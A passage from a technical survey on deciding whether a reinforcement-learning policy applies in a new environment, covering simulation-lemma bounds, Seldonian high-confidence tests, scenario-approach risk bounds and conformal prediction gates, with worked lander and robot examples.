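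Performance can drop sharply without a jump in the dynamics, as the pendulum's speed cap showed. Small differences at each step can build up over an episode. The square of 1−γ in the lemma accounts for this build-up and is also why the certified radius is so small.

### When similar environments still need different training

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, asked whether it is easy to find one policy for many environments when their dynamics and rewards are similar. They considered episodes of H steps whose total reward never exceeds 1. Their version of the lemma limits the change in value to H times the sum of the per-step differences in reward and transitions, with the transition difference measured as half the L1 distance. When both differences are much smaller than 1/H, training in one environment is enough. With 100 steps,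 however, a reward difference of 0.01 per step could add up to the maximum total reward.

Malik and colleagues prove that sensible training cannot always avoid this worst case. They construct branching environments with identical, deterministic transitions and rewards that differ by roughly 1/H per step. Each environment is easy to solve separately, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Even so, finding a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of the best linear policy (one that ranks actions by a weighted sum of features) can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the episode length or the number of features, whichever gives the smaller total. The shared solution is hard to find among the tree's many possible paths, and solving individual environments gives little information about it.

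Malik and colleagues get a positive result by requiring one policy to be nearly optimal from every state in every environment, not just from the start. If the environments also share the same deterministic transitions, their algorithm needs only a polynomial number of queries, however much the rewards differ. They conclude that the simulation lemma measures similarity in the wrong way for generalization.

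The hardness result concerns finding a policy. Judging a finished policy is much easier if the operator can run it, since averaging the return over a moderate number of episodes gives an estimate. But for an operator who has only the context, the result means that almost identical dynamics, and even the existence of a policy that works everywhere, are not evidence that the operator's own policy works everywhere.

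### Linearizing around a training context

A worst-case bound ignores the direction of a change. It permits the same loss whether gravity gets stronger or weaker. The context-enhanced Bellman equation, introduced in 2025 in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, uses the direction as well as the distance. A Bellman equation is the kind of recursion that defined V₁ above. The new version replaces the true dynamics and rewards of a context c with straight-line approximations around the training context c₀. For deterministic dynamics f, the predicted next state is

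f(s, a; c₀) + ∂f/∂c · (c − c₀),

and the reward gets a similar correction, which also includes the effect of the shifted next state.

In the pendulum, the gravity term in the rod's acceleration is (3g/2l) sin θ. This term is proportional to g, so a straight line describes a change in gravity exactly. A straight line only approximates the effect of changing the length l, because l is in the denominator. At the default settings, the factor in front of sin θ is 15. For a rod 10% longer, the straight line gives 13.5, while the true factor is about 13.64. For a rod 20% longer, it gives 12 instead of 12.5. For a rod twice as long, it gives 0, which would mean gravity has no effect, but the true factor is 7.5.

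The method turns recorded experience into approximate experience from nearby contexts. For each recorded step, the agent picks a small random change in context, shifts the next state and reward by the predicted amounts, and trains on the result as though it came from the new context. This requires derivatives of the dynamics and reward with respect to the context, which a simulator or known equations may provide.

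The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, the error in predicted value grows at most with the square of the context distance. The result requires smooth dynamics and rewards and, in the deterministic case, a condition on γ like the one above. In a small grid world where the agent slips with probability 0.1, exact calculations for 100 nearby slip probabilities matched the theory, with a slope of about 2 when error is plotted against distance on logarithmic axes.

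The larger experiments tested the trained policies rather than the predictions. They compared the new method with training in a single context and with training in real neighbouring contexts, which requires more resources. On a pendulum with adjustable gravity and a target torque, the new method consistently beat single-context training, and at target torques above 0.6 it did much better than training in real neighbouring contexts. On a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed, the new method performed nearly as well at target speeds from 0 to 2 as in the training context. At target speeds above 2.6, single-context training did best.

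An operator could use this idea in a gate by solving the linearized equation for an existing policy and comparing the predicted return with the threshold. Close to the training context, this should be far more informative than the simulation lemma, whose margin shrinks only in proportion to distance. To guarantee the result, the operator would have to subtract the largest possible error, which depends on limits to the second derivatives across all states and contexts in range. Those limits are usually no easier to establish than L_p. The method can also miss the point at which a parameter starts to matter. Whenever the pendulum's rod is moving more slowly than its speed cap, the derivative with respect to the cap is zero, so the linear approximation predicts that lowering the cap has no effect.

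### Fitting the loss to distance

Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, do without derivatives and model performance directly. They assume that a policy trained in context x loses performance in proportion to distance:

predicted J in x′ = J in x − θ|x − x′|,

where θ is a slope. Their aim is to choose a few training contexts well. After training a policy in one context, the algorithm tests it across the whole range. It then uses a Gaussian process, a type of regression that also reports its own uncertainty, to estimate how well a policy trained in each remaining context would do at home. It subtracts the predicted loss with distance, picks the context that promises the greatest improvement over the policies already trained, and repeats. Each target context finally gets whichever trained policy works best there.

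They tested this on traffic control and on a set of other control problems, including simulated robots, varying one feature at a time. In the second group, the feature ranged from 0.1 to 10 times its default across 100 contexts. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all contexts and tasks. The oracle picks training contexts knowing how every policy performs in every context.

| Method | Policies trained | Traffic | Control |
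|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all contexts, with context as input | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| A separate policy for every context | 40 to 100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| Randomly chosen training contexts | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Oracle | 40 to 100 | 0.785 | 0.930 |

Fifteen policies trained in well-chosen contexts outperformed a separate policy for every context, which shows how far some policies transfer. But choosing the training contexts at random worked almost as well as using the model, so these scores are weak evidence that the model predicts losses accurately. Cho and colleagues tested its accuracy directly by correlating predicted with actual losses. For many tasks the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5, so the straight line explained roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for eco-driving (fuel-efficient driving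 through traffic lights). It was close to zero for HalfCheetah, a running robot, yet the method still came within 0.05 of the oracle there. Because the algorithm tests every policy before assigning it, it can choose training contexts despite prediction errors that a gate could not tolerate.

The line also predicts equal losses on both sides of the training context and never a gain, so it would fail to predict the lander's safer descents on Pluto. It handles only one feature at a time, a limitation that Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

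When used as a gate, the model accepts any context within (J₀ − j)/θ of the training context. This distance has the same form as the certified radius, with θ in place of K. But K bounds how fast performance can change, while θ is only a typical slope, so performance can fall faster than θ in some contexts. Suppose a lander scores 90 at its training gravity, the threshold is 80, and θ is 5 points per m/s². The gate would accept any gravity within 2 m/s² of the training value. If performance actually falls by 15 points over the first 1 m/s² of extra gravity, the lander would score 75 there, and the gate would wrongly accept that gravity.

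## Testing a policy on sampled environments before releasing it

A certified radius depends on constants that are hard to establish. Engineers can avoid those constants by running the finished policy in a random sample of environments and analyzing the results statistically. This requires no assumption about how performance varies with the context, but the sampled environments and those the policy will face later must come from the same distribution.

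### Seldonian algorithms

The best-known method of this kind belongs to a family that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when a result is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm a takes data D and returns a solution a(D), such as a policy. It is Seldonian if

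Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the data is random here. If researchers collected fresh data many times and reran the algorithm each time, it would return an unacceptable solution in at most a fraction δ of the runs.

To make this possible, the algorithm must be allowed to return nothing, an output Thomas and colleagues call "No Solution Found". According to their project's website, UMass' *AI Safety*, this may occur because the user asked for something impossible or supplied too little data for the confidence requested. An operator who sees No Solution Found therefore cannot conclude that the policy is bad.

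Thomas and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin to inject before a meal, under the constraint that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the existing policy did. A conventional learning algorithm often proposed policies that broke this constraint, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

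Each data point in that experiment was one day of treatment. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea with each environment as a data point, so that the guarantee extends to environments the agent has never encountered.

### Train on some environments, test on the others

A high confidence generalization algorithm starts with a set of accessible environments, drawn independently from some distribution. It splits the set in two and trains a policy on the first part. It then runs the policy in the second part and uses the returns to compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's average return over the whole distribution. If the bound is at least the threshold j, the algorithm outputs the policy. Otherwise it outputs No Solution Found.

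The guarantee is that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ, where "unsafe" means that the policy's true average over the distribution is below j. With δ = 0.1, a policy that passes may still work in fewer than 90% of environments, because the threshold applies to an average. The share of passing policies that are unsafe can also exceed 10%. If a team submitted 100 unsafe policies, each with its own test environments, about ten could pass, and all ten would be unsafe.

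The split is necessary because training selects policies that do well in the training environments, and some of that success is luck. Suppose 1,000 policies each succeed in a random half of all environments. Among 20 training environments, the best of these policies will almost certainly succeed in at least 16, an apparent success rate of 80%, but its rate in new environments is still 50%. A confidence bound computed from the training results would be wrong because it assumes that the policy was not chosen for those results.

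The same thing can happen on a smaller scale after training, when engineers adjust a policy that failed the test and test it again. Ten unsafe policies, each with a 10% chance of passing on fresh environments, have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass. Reusing the old test environments can raise that chance, because the adjustments start to fit them. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which concerns agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, makes the choice among several policies part of the algorithm. The algorithm computes a lower bound for each candidate, keeps those that satisfy the constraints, and selects the one with the highest estimated return, or gives no solution if none qualifies. Dividing δ by the number of candidates is a simple way to keep the overall error of such a procedure below δ.

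There is also a way to avoid splitting the environments at all. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, bound a robot's average cost in new environments using the training environments themselves. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a stated error.) Their method trains a probability distribution over policies and penalizes it for moving away from a distribution fixed in advance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard margin of this type for N environments is

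√[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where KL measures how far training has moved the distribution. With 200 environments, δ = 0.1 and a KL of 5, the margin is about 0.16. Holding back half of the environments and using the Hoeffding bound described next gives a smaller margin, about 0.11, but leaves only 100 environments for training.

### How many environments a release takes

The safest version of Kostas and colleagues' test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the returns are independent and lie within a known range. If the range is 0 to 1 and the policy averages X̄ over n test environments, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true average is at least

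X̄ − √[ln(1/δ) / 2n].

For 100 test environments and δ = 0.1, the margin is √(2.303/200), or about 0.107. A policy that averages 0.85 narrowly misses a threshold of 0.75, because its lower bound is 0.743. Halving the margin takes four times as many environments, while reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes only twice as many for the same margin.

For this bound, the number of environments matters. You can learn a lot about ten environments from a thousand episodes in each, but those environments are still only ten draws from the distribution, so it is better to run one episode in each of 100 environments.

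The second version uses Student's t-test, which relies on the observed spread of returns instead of their full possible range. Its lower bound is X̄ − t·s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from a standard table (about 1.3 when δ = 0.1 and n is large). The table below shows how many test environments each version needs before a policy can be released, assuming δ = 0.1 and s = 0.2.

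| Test average minus threshold | Environments needed, Hoeffding | Environments needed, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 116 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 461 | 28 |
| 0.02 | 2,879 | 166 |
| 0.01 | 11,513 | 659 |

The t-test gets its advantage by assuming that the average return follows a normal distribution, which is rarely exactly true. This makes it only "quasi-Seldonian", Thomas and colleagues' term for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions. The approximation improves as n grows but can be poor when n is small.

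Kostas and colleagues tested their algorithms in a gridworld, where an agent moves between cells, and on a simulated arm. They set δ to 0.1 and used 10,000 held-out environments to check whether the policies that passed were safe. A sample of that size estimates an average on a 0-to-1 scale to within about 0.014, with 95% confidence. The t-test version was unreliable when it had few environments.

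For example, suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a policy earns 1 in 90% of environments and 0 in the rest, for a true average of 0.9. A test on ten environments has a 35% chance of including none of the bad ones. All ten returns are then 1, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the t-test's lower bound is 1. The algorithm therefore releases an unsafe policy 35% of the time, although δ is 10%. The error rate first drops below 10% with 22 test environments. The Hoeffding version avoids this error, but it needs 461 test environments to release even a perfect policy against the same threshold. The t-test performs worst when failures are rare and severe, and a lander's operator fears such failures most.

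### Testing the worst environments instead of the average

A policy's average return can be high even if it does badly in a minority of environments, so Kostas and colleagues also provide a version based on conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α = 0.1, CVaR is the average return over the worst 10% of outcomes. In the example above it is 0, because the worst tenth of environments all return 0. A user who required a CVaR of at least 0.5 would want the algorithm to reject this policy, even though its average return is 0.9.

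Estimating CVaR takes far more data, because only the worst outcomes contribute to it. One standard inequality gives a margin of at most the Hoeffding margin divided by α. With 100 test environments, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 1.07, which is wider than the whole 0-to-1 scale, so no policy could pass. Getting the margin back down to 0.107 takes 10,000 test environments. Sharper inequalities exist, but a sample of 100 contains only about ten environments from the worst tenth, which is too few for any method to provide much information about that tenth.

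If the test runs only one episode per environment, the worst outcomes include unlucky episodes in good environments. To find the worst environments, the engineers have to run enough episodes in each environment to estimate its expected return.

### Using known contexts to sharpen the average

Unlike the tests so far, the one by Kostas and colleagues uses the context, through a control variate, a statistical method for reducing noise in an estimate. They predict the policy's return in each environment from that environment's known parameters, then use the predictions to correct for a sample that happened to be unusually easy or hard.

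For the lander, suppose a regression predicts a return Z from the gravity, while the actual return is X. The engineers run the policy in only 100 environments, but they can compute Z for a million gravities at almost no cost, so they know the average prediction over the distribution almost exactly. They estimate the true average return as

(average of X − Z over the tested environments) + (average of Z over the distribution).

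If the sample contains too many low-gravity environments, X and Z are both higher than usual, and the excess mostly cancels. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the engineers fitted the regression on other environments. Good predictions make it more precise. With the best scaling of Z, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual returns. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 81%, about as much as testing five times as many environments would, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

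The benefit depends on which confidence bound the engineers use. The t-test gives a smaller margin because the differences X − Z vary less than the returns do. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of possible values instead of their variance. If X and Z can each range from 0 to 1, their difference can range from −1 to 1, so subtracting the prediction doubles the margin, from 0.107 to 0.215. With this bound, subtracting helps only if the engineers can guarantee that the predictions are never far off. For example, if every prediction is within 0.2 of the true return, the margin falls to 0.043.

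Kostas and colleagues use the regression inside the control variate only to estimate the average return, where its errors do little harm. The regression predicts a return from a context, so it could also be used as a gate, but its errors would matter more there. A regression that predicts 0.3 too much under strong gravity and 0.3 too little under weak gravity can still make a good control variate. As a gate, it would make false acceptances under strong gravity and false refusals under weak gravity.

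### The scenario approach

Other work bounds how often a policy will perform poorly in a new environment. It uses the scenario approach, an optimization technique that replaces a set of possible conditions too large to handle with a finite random sample, then calculates how likely a new condition is to make the solution fail.

In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) study a drone carrying a payload across a valley. The weather sets the parameters of the MDP, and past records provide a sample of days. Software solves the MDP for each sampled day and checks whether the drone can complete its mission with the required probability. From the proportion of days that pass this check, they calculate bounds on the probability that a new day will pass. The calculation only counts how many days pass and fail, so the number of days needed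 does not depend on the size of the MDP or the number of weather parameters, which reaches 900 in one experiment. Several thousand samples gave tight bounds.

However, Badings and colleagues assume that the operator observes the weather and may choose a different policy each day. If their method gives 80%, then on 80% of days some policy can complete the mission. This is how often the task is solvable, and no single policy can be applicable more often than that.

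Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, look for a single policy that works without knowledge of the parameters. They choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the sampled environments, then bound the risk that it will do worse in a new environment. They warn that a policy with unlimited memory can overfit, performing best on the sample but generalizing poorly. They also show why considering the worst case for each transition separately is too cautious. For example, wind may push a drone left into one obstacle or right into another, but it is unlikely to do both on the same flight.

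Rickard and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities of every sampled environment are fully known. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, drop that assumption and learn a model of each environment from sample runs. Like Kostas and colleagues, they train on one set of environments and verify on another.

Their first theorem covers the simpler case, where the policy's performance in each verification environment can be calculated exactly. Take N verification environments and let J_min be the policy's worst performance among them. Then, with confidence 1 − η, the probability that a newly drawn environment gives a performance below J_min is at most

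ε = 1 − η^(1/N).

J_min can be too high only if none of the N verification environments came from the worst fraction ε of all environments, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this probability equal to η gives the formula. With N = 300 and 99% confidence, ε is about 1.5%.

The second theorem covers models learned from data. Some of these models may be wrong, so its bound is looser. In most of Schnitzer and colleagues' benchmarks, 300 verification environments gave a bound of 2.7% at 99% confidence. When they checked the policies in new environments, the policies fell short of the certified level in 0.2% to 0.5% of cases. For Firewire, a model of a network protocol, they used 150 verification environments and got a bound of 5.5%.

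The difference between 2.7% and the observed rates is about what one should expect. On average, one environment in 301, or 0.33%, is worse than the worst of 300 random ones. The bound has to be several times higher because it must hold for all but 1% of possible samples, including unusually lucky ones. Much of the remaining gap comes from the learned models. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) reduces it by using the fact that one parameter often affects many transitions. If the same wind acts on a drone throughout a zone, data from one part of the zone also narrows the uncertainty in the others. This produced much tighter estimates than treating each transition separately.

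### From a performance level to the user's threshold

The scenario theorem produces a performance level, but a user normally starts with a threshold j. If J_min is at least j, the policy will be inapplicable in at most a fraction ε of new environments. If J_min is below j because of a few bad results, the policy may still be good enough for a user who can tolerate some risk. The engineers can then count the verification environments where the policy missed the threshold and apply the binomial distribution. The following figures assume 300 verification environments, 99% confidence and exactly known performance in each.

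| Environments where the policy missed the threshold | Largest share of new environments where it would miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 6.6% |

The same calculation can also show that a policy rarely applies. If the policy met the threshold in only ten of the 300 environments, then with 99% confidence it is applicable in at most 6.6% of the distribution. That is strong evidence for withholding it, and No Solution Found provides nothing comparable. An algorithm of the kind Kostas and colleagues describe could provide similar evidence by also computing an upper confidence bound on the average and reporting a failure whenever that bound is below j.

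Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. In *SMC-ES*, a scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The guarantee limits the probability that a new scenario will violate the safety constraints or earn less than a declared minimum reward. Schnitzer and colleagues' guarantee concerns the policy's average performance or success rate within each environment, whereas this one covers individual runs, which suits a lander because it descends only once.

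*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) comes closer to a gate. The method solves the MDP at sampled parameter values and fits a polynomial that predicts the result from the parameters. The scenario theorem certifies that the prediction error exceeds a margin λ in at most a fraction ε of the parameter space. If engineers fitted the same kind of polynomial to one policy's returns, they could accept any context where the prediction minus λ was at least j and reject any where the prediction plus λ was below j. However, the certificate does not identify where the large errors are, so a particular context could be one of the exceptions. The paper's experiments also use a fit that takes less computation, but its margin only covers the errors on the training sample and has no such certificate.

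### Environments from outside the sample

The guarantees above hold only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the test environments. Suppose the lander in the 2021 *CARL* experiment were tested on gravities from its training distribution. A gravity as strong as Earth's would come up less than once in 70,000 draws, so a lander that crashed every time under such gravity could pass any of these tests with 10,000 environments, and the guarantee would still be correct.

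A risk bound from testing can be adjusted for a small change in the distribution if the change has a known limit. For example, if no context is more than three times as likely in deployment as in testing, a risk bound of 2.7% becomes 8.1%. No such limit exists if deployment includes a gravity value that the test distribution could never have produced, and drawing more samples from that distribution does not help.

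*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that the guarantees are distribution-free because the required sample size is the same for any underlying distribution. Engineers don't need to know the distribution's shape, but they still have to sample from the right one, because each guarantee holds only for the distribution sampled. The survey also notes that a scenario guarantee contains two probabilities: it gives high confidence that the risk is low, but not that it is zero. Where even a small risk is unacceptable, the survey recommends methods that limit how fast performance can change between samples, though these require the constants that sampling was meant to avoid.

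Kostas and colleagues leave extrapolation beyond the sampled distribution to future work, apart from one suggestion that rests on an added assumption about the worst cases. For example, if the operator knew that the policy would do at least as well in the new environment as in the worst 10% of the sampled ones, then a lower bound on CVaR would apply there too. Testing in the sampled environments could not confirm that assumption.

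Benjamins and colleagues cite these algorithms in Appendix G.5, but their proposal concerns out-of-distribution contexts. The algorithms bound the average outcome, or the worst share of outcomes, for environments from the original distribution. They use the context, if at all, only to tighten that bound, so the proposal requires considerably more than they provide.

The simplest remedy is to test the policy in the new environment, if the operator can run it there. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) tests a robot that learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink from demonstrations with no other objects on the table. The researchers expected a second red object to confuse the robot and objects of other colours to be harmless, and they ran the policy 50 times in each setting. It succeeded 4 times with the second red object and 38 times with the objects of other colours,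 so its success rates were at least 3.5% and 64.1%, each with 95% confidence. A user who required a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy when the other objects were not red.

Ruling the policy out in the first setting requires an upper bound on its success rate. With 4 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate is below about 17%, again at 95% confidence, so the policy is clearly inapplicable there. This test involved 46 failed attempts, which is acceptable with a cup of ice but not with a spacecraft.

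## From an average guarantee to a verdict on one context

Suppose a policy's expected return is 0.95 in 90% of contexts and 0.10 in the other 10%. Its average return is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, which is above a threshold of 0.8. With 1,000 test environments, it would almost certainly pass the Hoeffding test that Kostas and colleagues use. But an operator who knows that the next context is one of the bad 10% should not use the policy.

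The test gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over contexts drawn from a distribution, but the operator wants a conditional guarantee, which holds for a particular context or group of contexts. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

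### Turning a return predictor into a gate

Engineers can run the policy in a sample of environments and fit a regression that predicts the policy's return from the context the operator knows. Unlike a control variate, a gate relies on each individual prediction, so the engineers have to measure how wrong the predictions can be.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns those measurements into a guarantee. Write Ĵ(c) for the predicted return in context c. The engineers draw n more contexts that played no part in fitting the regression, measure the policy's return Jᵢ in each, and record how much the regression overpredicted:

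eᵢ = Ĵ(cᵢ) − Jᵢ.

Let q be the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (1 − δ)(n + 1) rounded up. The lower bound for a new context c is

L(c) = Ĵ(c) − q,

and the gate accepts c if L(c) ≥ j. The guarantee is that the true return falls below L(c) with probability at most δ.

The proof requires only that the held-out contexts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it exceeds q with probability at most δ. This holds for any regression, even an inaccurate one, and for any relationship between context and return.

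With 99 held-out contexts and δ = 0.05, k is 95, so q is the fifth-largest error. Suppose q is 30 points for a lander with a threshold of 200. The gate accepts a gravity where the regression predicts 245, because the bound is 215, and refuses one where it predicts 220, because the bound is 190. For δ = 0.05, at least 19 held-out contexts are necessary. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no finite q gives the guarantee and the gate refuses every context.

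To rule the policy out, the engineers also need an upper bound, which they get by repeating the calculation with the underpredictions, Jᵢ − Ĵ(cᵢ). If this gives a margin of 25 points, a gravity with a predicted return of 120 has an upper bound of 145, and the operator can conclude that the policy does not apply there. The gravity with a prediction of 220 has bounds of 190 and 245, so the operator cannot conclude whether the policy applies.

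The guarantee holds regardless of the regression's quality, but a poor regression can make the gate useless. In the opening example, a regression that ignores the context and predicts 0.95 everywhere has an error of 0 in 90% of contexts and 0.85 in the rest. With δ = 0.05 and many held-out contexts, q is 0.85, the lower bound is 0.10 everywhere, and the gate never accepts. With δ = 0.15, q is 0 and the gate accepts every context, including the bad 10%. Both gates satisfy the guarantee. A regression that distinguishes the good contexts from the bad ones has errors close to 0 in both groups, and its gate accepts the good contexts and refuses the bad ones.

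Real predictors may be closer to the useless one. On many tasks, even after the best rescaling, the errors of Cho and colleagues' straight-line model would have 87% to 95% of the spread of the losses, so a conformal margin around the model's predictions would be almost as wide as one that ignored the context.

To bound the expected return in a single context, the engineers should make each Jᵢ an average over many episodes in its held-out context. One episode per context was enough to estimate an average over environments, but here it gives a bound on the return of one future episode. Medarametla and Candès (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* that such a bound also works for the median return, at a lower confidence level. Wherever the median is below L(c), at least half of all episodes fall below L(c), so with δ = 0.05 the probability that the median is below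 L(c) is at most 0.10. This argument doesn't work for the expected return, because a rare crash can pull it far below the median.

### How often accepted contexts fail

If the gate accepts a context where the policy misses the threshold, the true return is below j while L(c) is at least j. The lower bound is therefore wrong, which gives

Pr(accept and fail) ≤ δ.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, prove a bound of the same form for decisions about whole policies instead of contexts. It is easy to misread. The probability covers all contexts, including those that the gate refuses and that therefore cannot produce a false acceptance. An operator about to use the policy cares about the accepted contexts alone, and dividing by the acceptance rate gives

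Pr(fail | accept) ≤ δ / Pr(accept).

| Share of contexts accepted | Largest failure rate among them, δ = 0.05 | Largest failure rate among them, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |

A gate with a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05) that accepts one context in five may be wrong about as many as a quarter of the contexts it accepts. Reducing δ to 0.01 lowers this limit to 5% only if the gate still accepts one context in five. It will usually accept fewer, because a smaller δ means a larger q.

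These are upper limits, but selection brings a gate closer to them because the gate accepts the contexts with the highest predictions. Some of those predictions are high only because the regression is wrong. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug discovery example in which conformal prediction had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the compounds it confidently labelled as active were mislabelled. The overall error rate can still be 1% if those compounds made up no more than about 3% of the total.

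Jin and Ren correct for this by calibrating only on the held-out cases that the same rule would have selected. If the rule is a fixed cut-off on the predicted return, they compute q using only the held-out contexts above the cut-off. The gate described above is harder to handle because its cut-off is j + q, and q depends on the held-out returns. Jin and Ren swap each held-out context in turn with the new one and check whether the gate would then have accepted the held-out context. Those that pass form the reference set, and a bound calibrated on this set holds with probability at least 1 − δ given that the gate accepted the new context.

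In tests on drug discovery and health risk data, ordinary conformal intervals were wrong more often than promised under some selection rules and less often under others, while the recalibrated intervals had the promised error rate. For a policy, the recalibrated bound may fall below j, and the operator then loses the reason for accepting the context. Accepting only the contexts whose new bound is still at least j is a further round of selection, which the guarantee does not cover.

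An operator with many contexts to judge can control the share of failures directly. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) developed a method for shortlisting candidates, such as job applicants or drugs, whose unseen outcome should exceed a given value. Applied to a policy, the method gives each new context a p-value. This is one plus the number of held-out contexts where the policy failed despite a predicted return at least as high as the new context's, all divided by n + 1, where n is the number of held-out contexts. With 999 held-out contexts and 30 such failures, the p-value is 0.031.

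For a batch of m contexts, the method sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kδ/m. It accepts the k contexts with the smallest p-values, which keeps the expected share of failures among them to at most δ. This would suit a company deciding at which of 200 sites to switch on a robot. It doesn't help the operator of one lander, because with a single context the method just accepts if the p-value is at most δ, and the guarantee again bounds only the probability of both accepting and failing.

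A simpler solution is for the engineers to finalize the gate and then test the policy on a fresh sample of the contexts it accepts, which form a distribution of their own. If the policy meets the threshold in all of 300 accepted contexts, then with 99% confidence it fails in at most 1.5% of the contexts that the gate accepts. If the gate accepts 20% of contexts, the engineers would have to draw about 1,500 but run the policy in only 300, since the gate can reject the others without a run.

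### Why no test covers every context

Even a low failure rate among accepted contexts is an average, but the operator has to judge one context. Ideally, the lower bound would hold with probability 1 − δ in each context separately. Barber and colleagues review proofs that no method can usefully achieve this without further assumptions. A method that provides this guarantee for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every context whose individual probability is zero.

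A gate with the conditional guarantee can hardly ever accept a gravity, even for a policy that works perfectly everywhere. A second policy could be identical to the perfect one except that it returns 0 in a tiny range of gravities around 3.71 m/s². If the range is narrow enough, a sample of 10,000 gravities will almost certainly miss it, so the two policies produce the same test data. The gate may accept 3.71 for the second policy with probability at most δ, and since it can't distinguish the policies, it can hardly ever accept 3.71 for the perfect one either. The same reasoning applies to every other gravity, so a gate that accepted at random with probability δ, without using the data, would do just as well.

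The exception matters in practice, for example when a robot carries only one of five payloads. Each payload then has a positive probability, and engineers can test it as often as they like. The argument also fails if they know that performance cannot drop so suddenly. To know that, they need a limit on how fast the return changes with the context, which depends on the same constants that made certified radii so hard to establish.

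Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would help. Suppose the error rate must be at most 5% in every group that contains at least 10% of contexts, however the group is defined. A crude way to meet this requirement is to set δ to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. This takes at least 199 held-out contexts instead of 19, and with exactly 199, q is the largest error. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can meet the requirement with intervals that are substantially narrower on average. The requirement is difficult because it covers every possible group, including those assembled from scattered contexts with nothing in common except that the predictor fails there.

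### Guarantees for chosen groups

If the engineers name the groups in advance, the simplest method is Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the contexts into non-overlapping groups and computes a separate q for each. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) applies it to robot motion. The groups depend on which part of the configuration space the robot is about to enter, because the size of prediction errors varies between parts.

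In the opening example, this makes even the regression that predicts 0.95 everywhere usable. Among the good contexts, q is 0, so the gate accepts them. Among the bad ones, q is 0.85, so the lower bound is 0.10 and the gate refuses them.

Grouping contexts requires more data, because each group needs at least 19 held-out contexts for δ = 0.05. Dividing gravity, friction and payload into five ranges each makes 125 groups, so the engineers need at least 2,375 held-out contexts, and more if some groups come up rarely. The guarantee is still only an average within each group, so a group of gravities from 5 to 7 m/s² can pass even if the policy fails at every gravity above 6.9 m/s².

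Engineers must also guess which divisions matter. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* notes that human intuition is often unreliable about which unfamiliar settings will harm a policy's performance. One response is to use many overlapping groups, as Barber and colleagues do. They compute q in every sufficiently large group that contains the new context and take the largest value. The groups could be all the balls in context space that hold at least 10% of contexts, so that the guarantee covers every neighbourhood that large.

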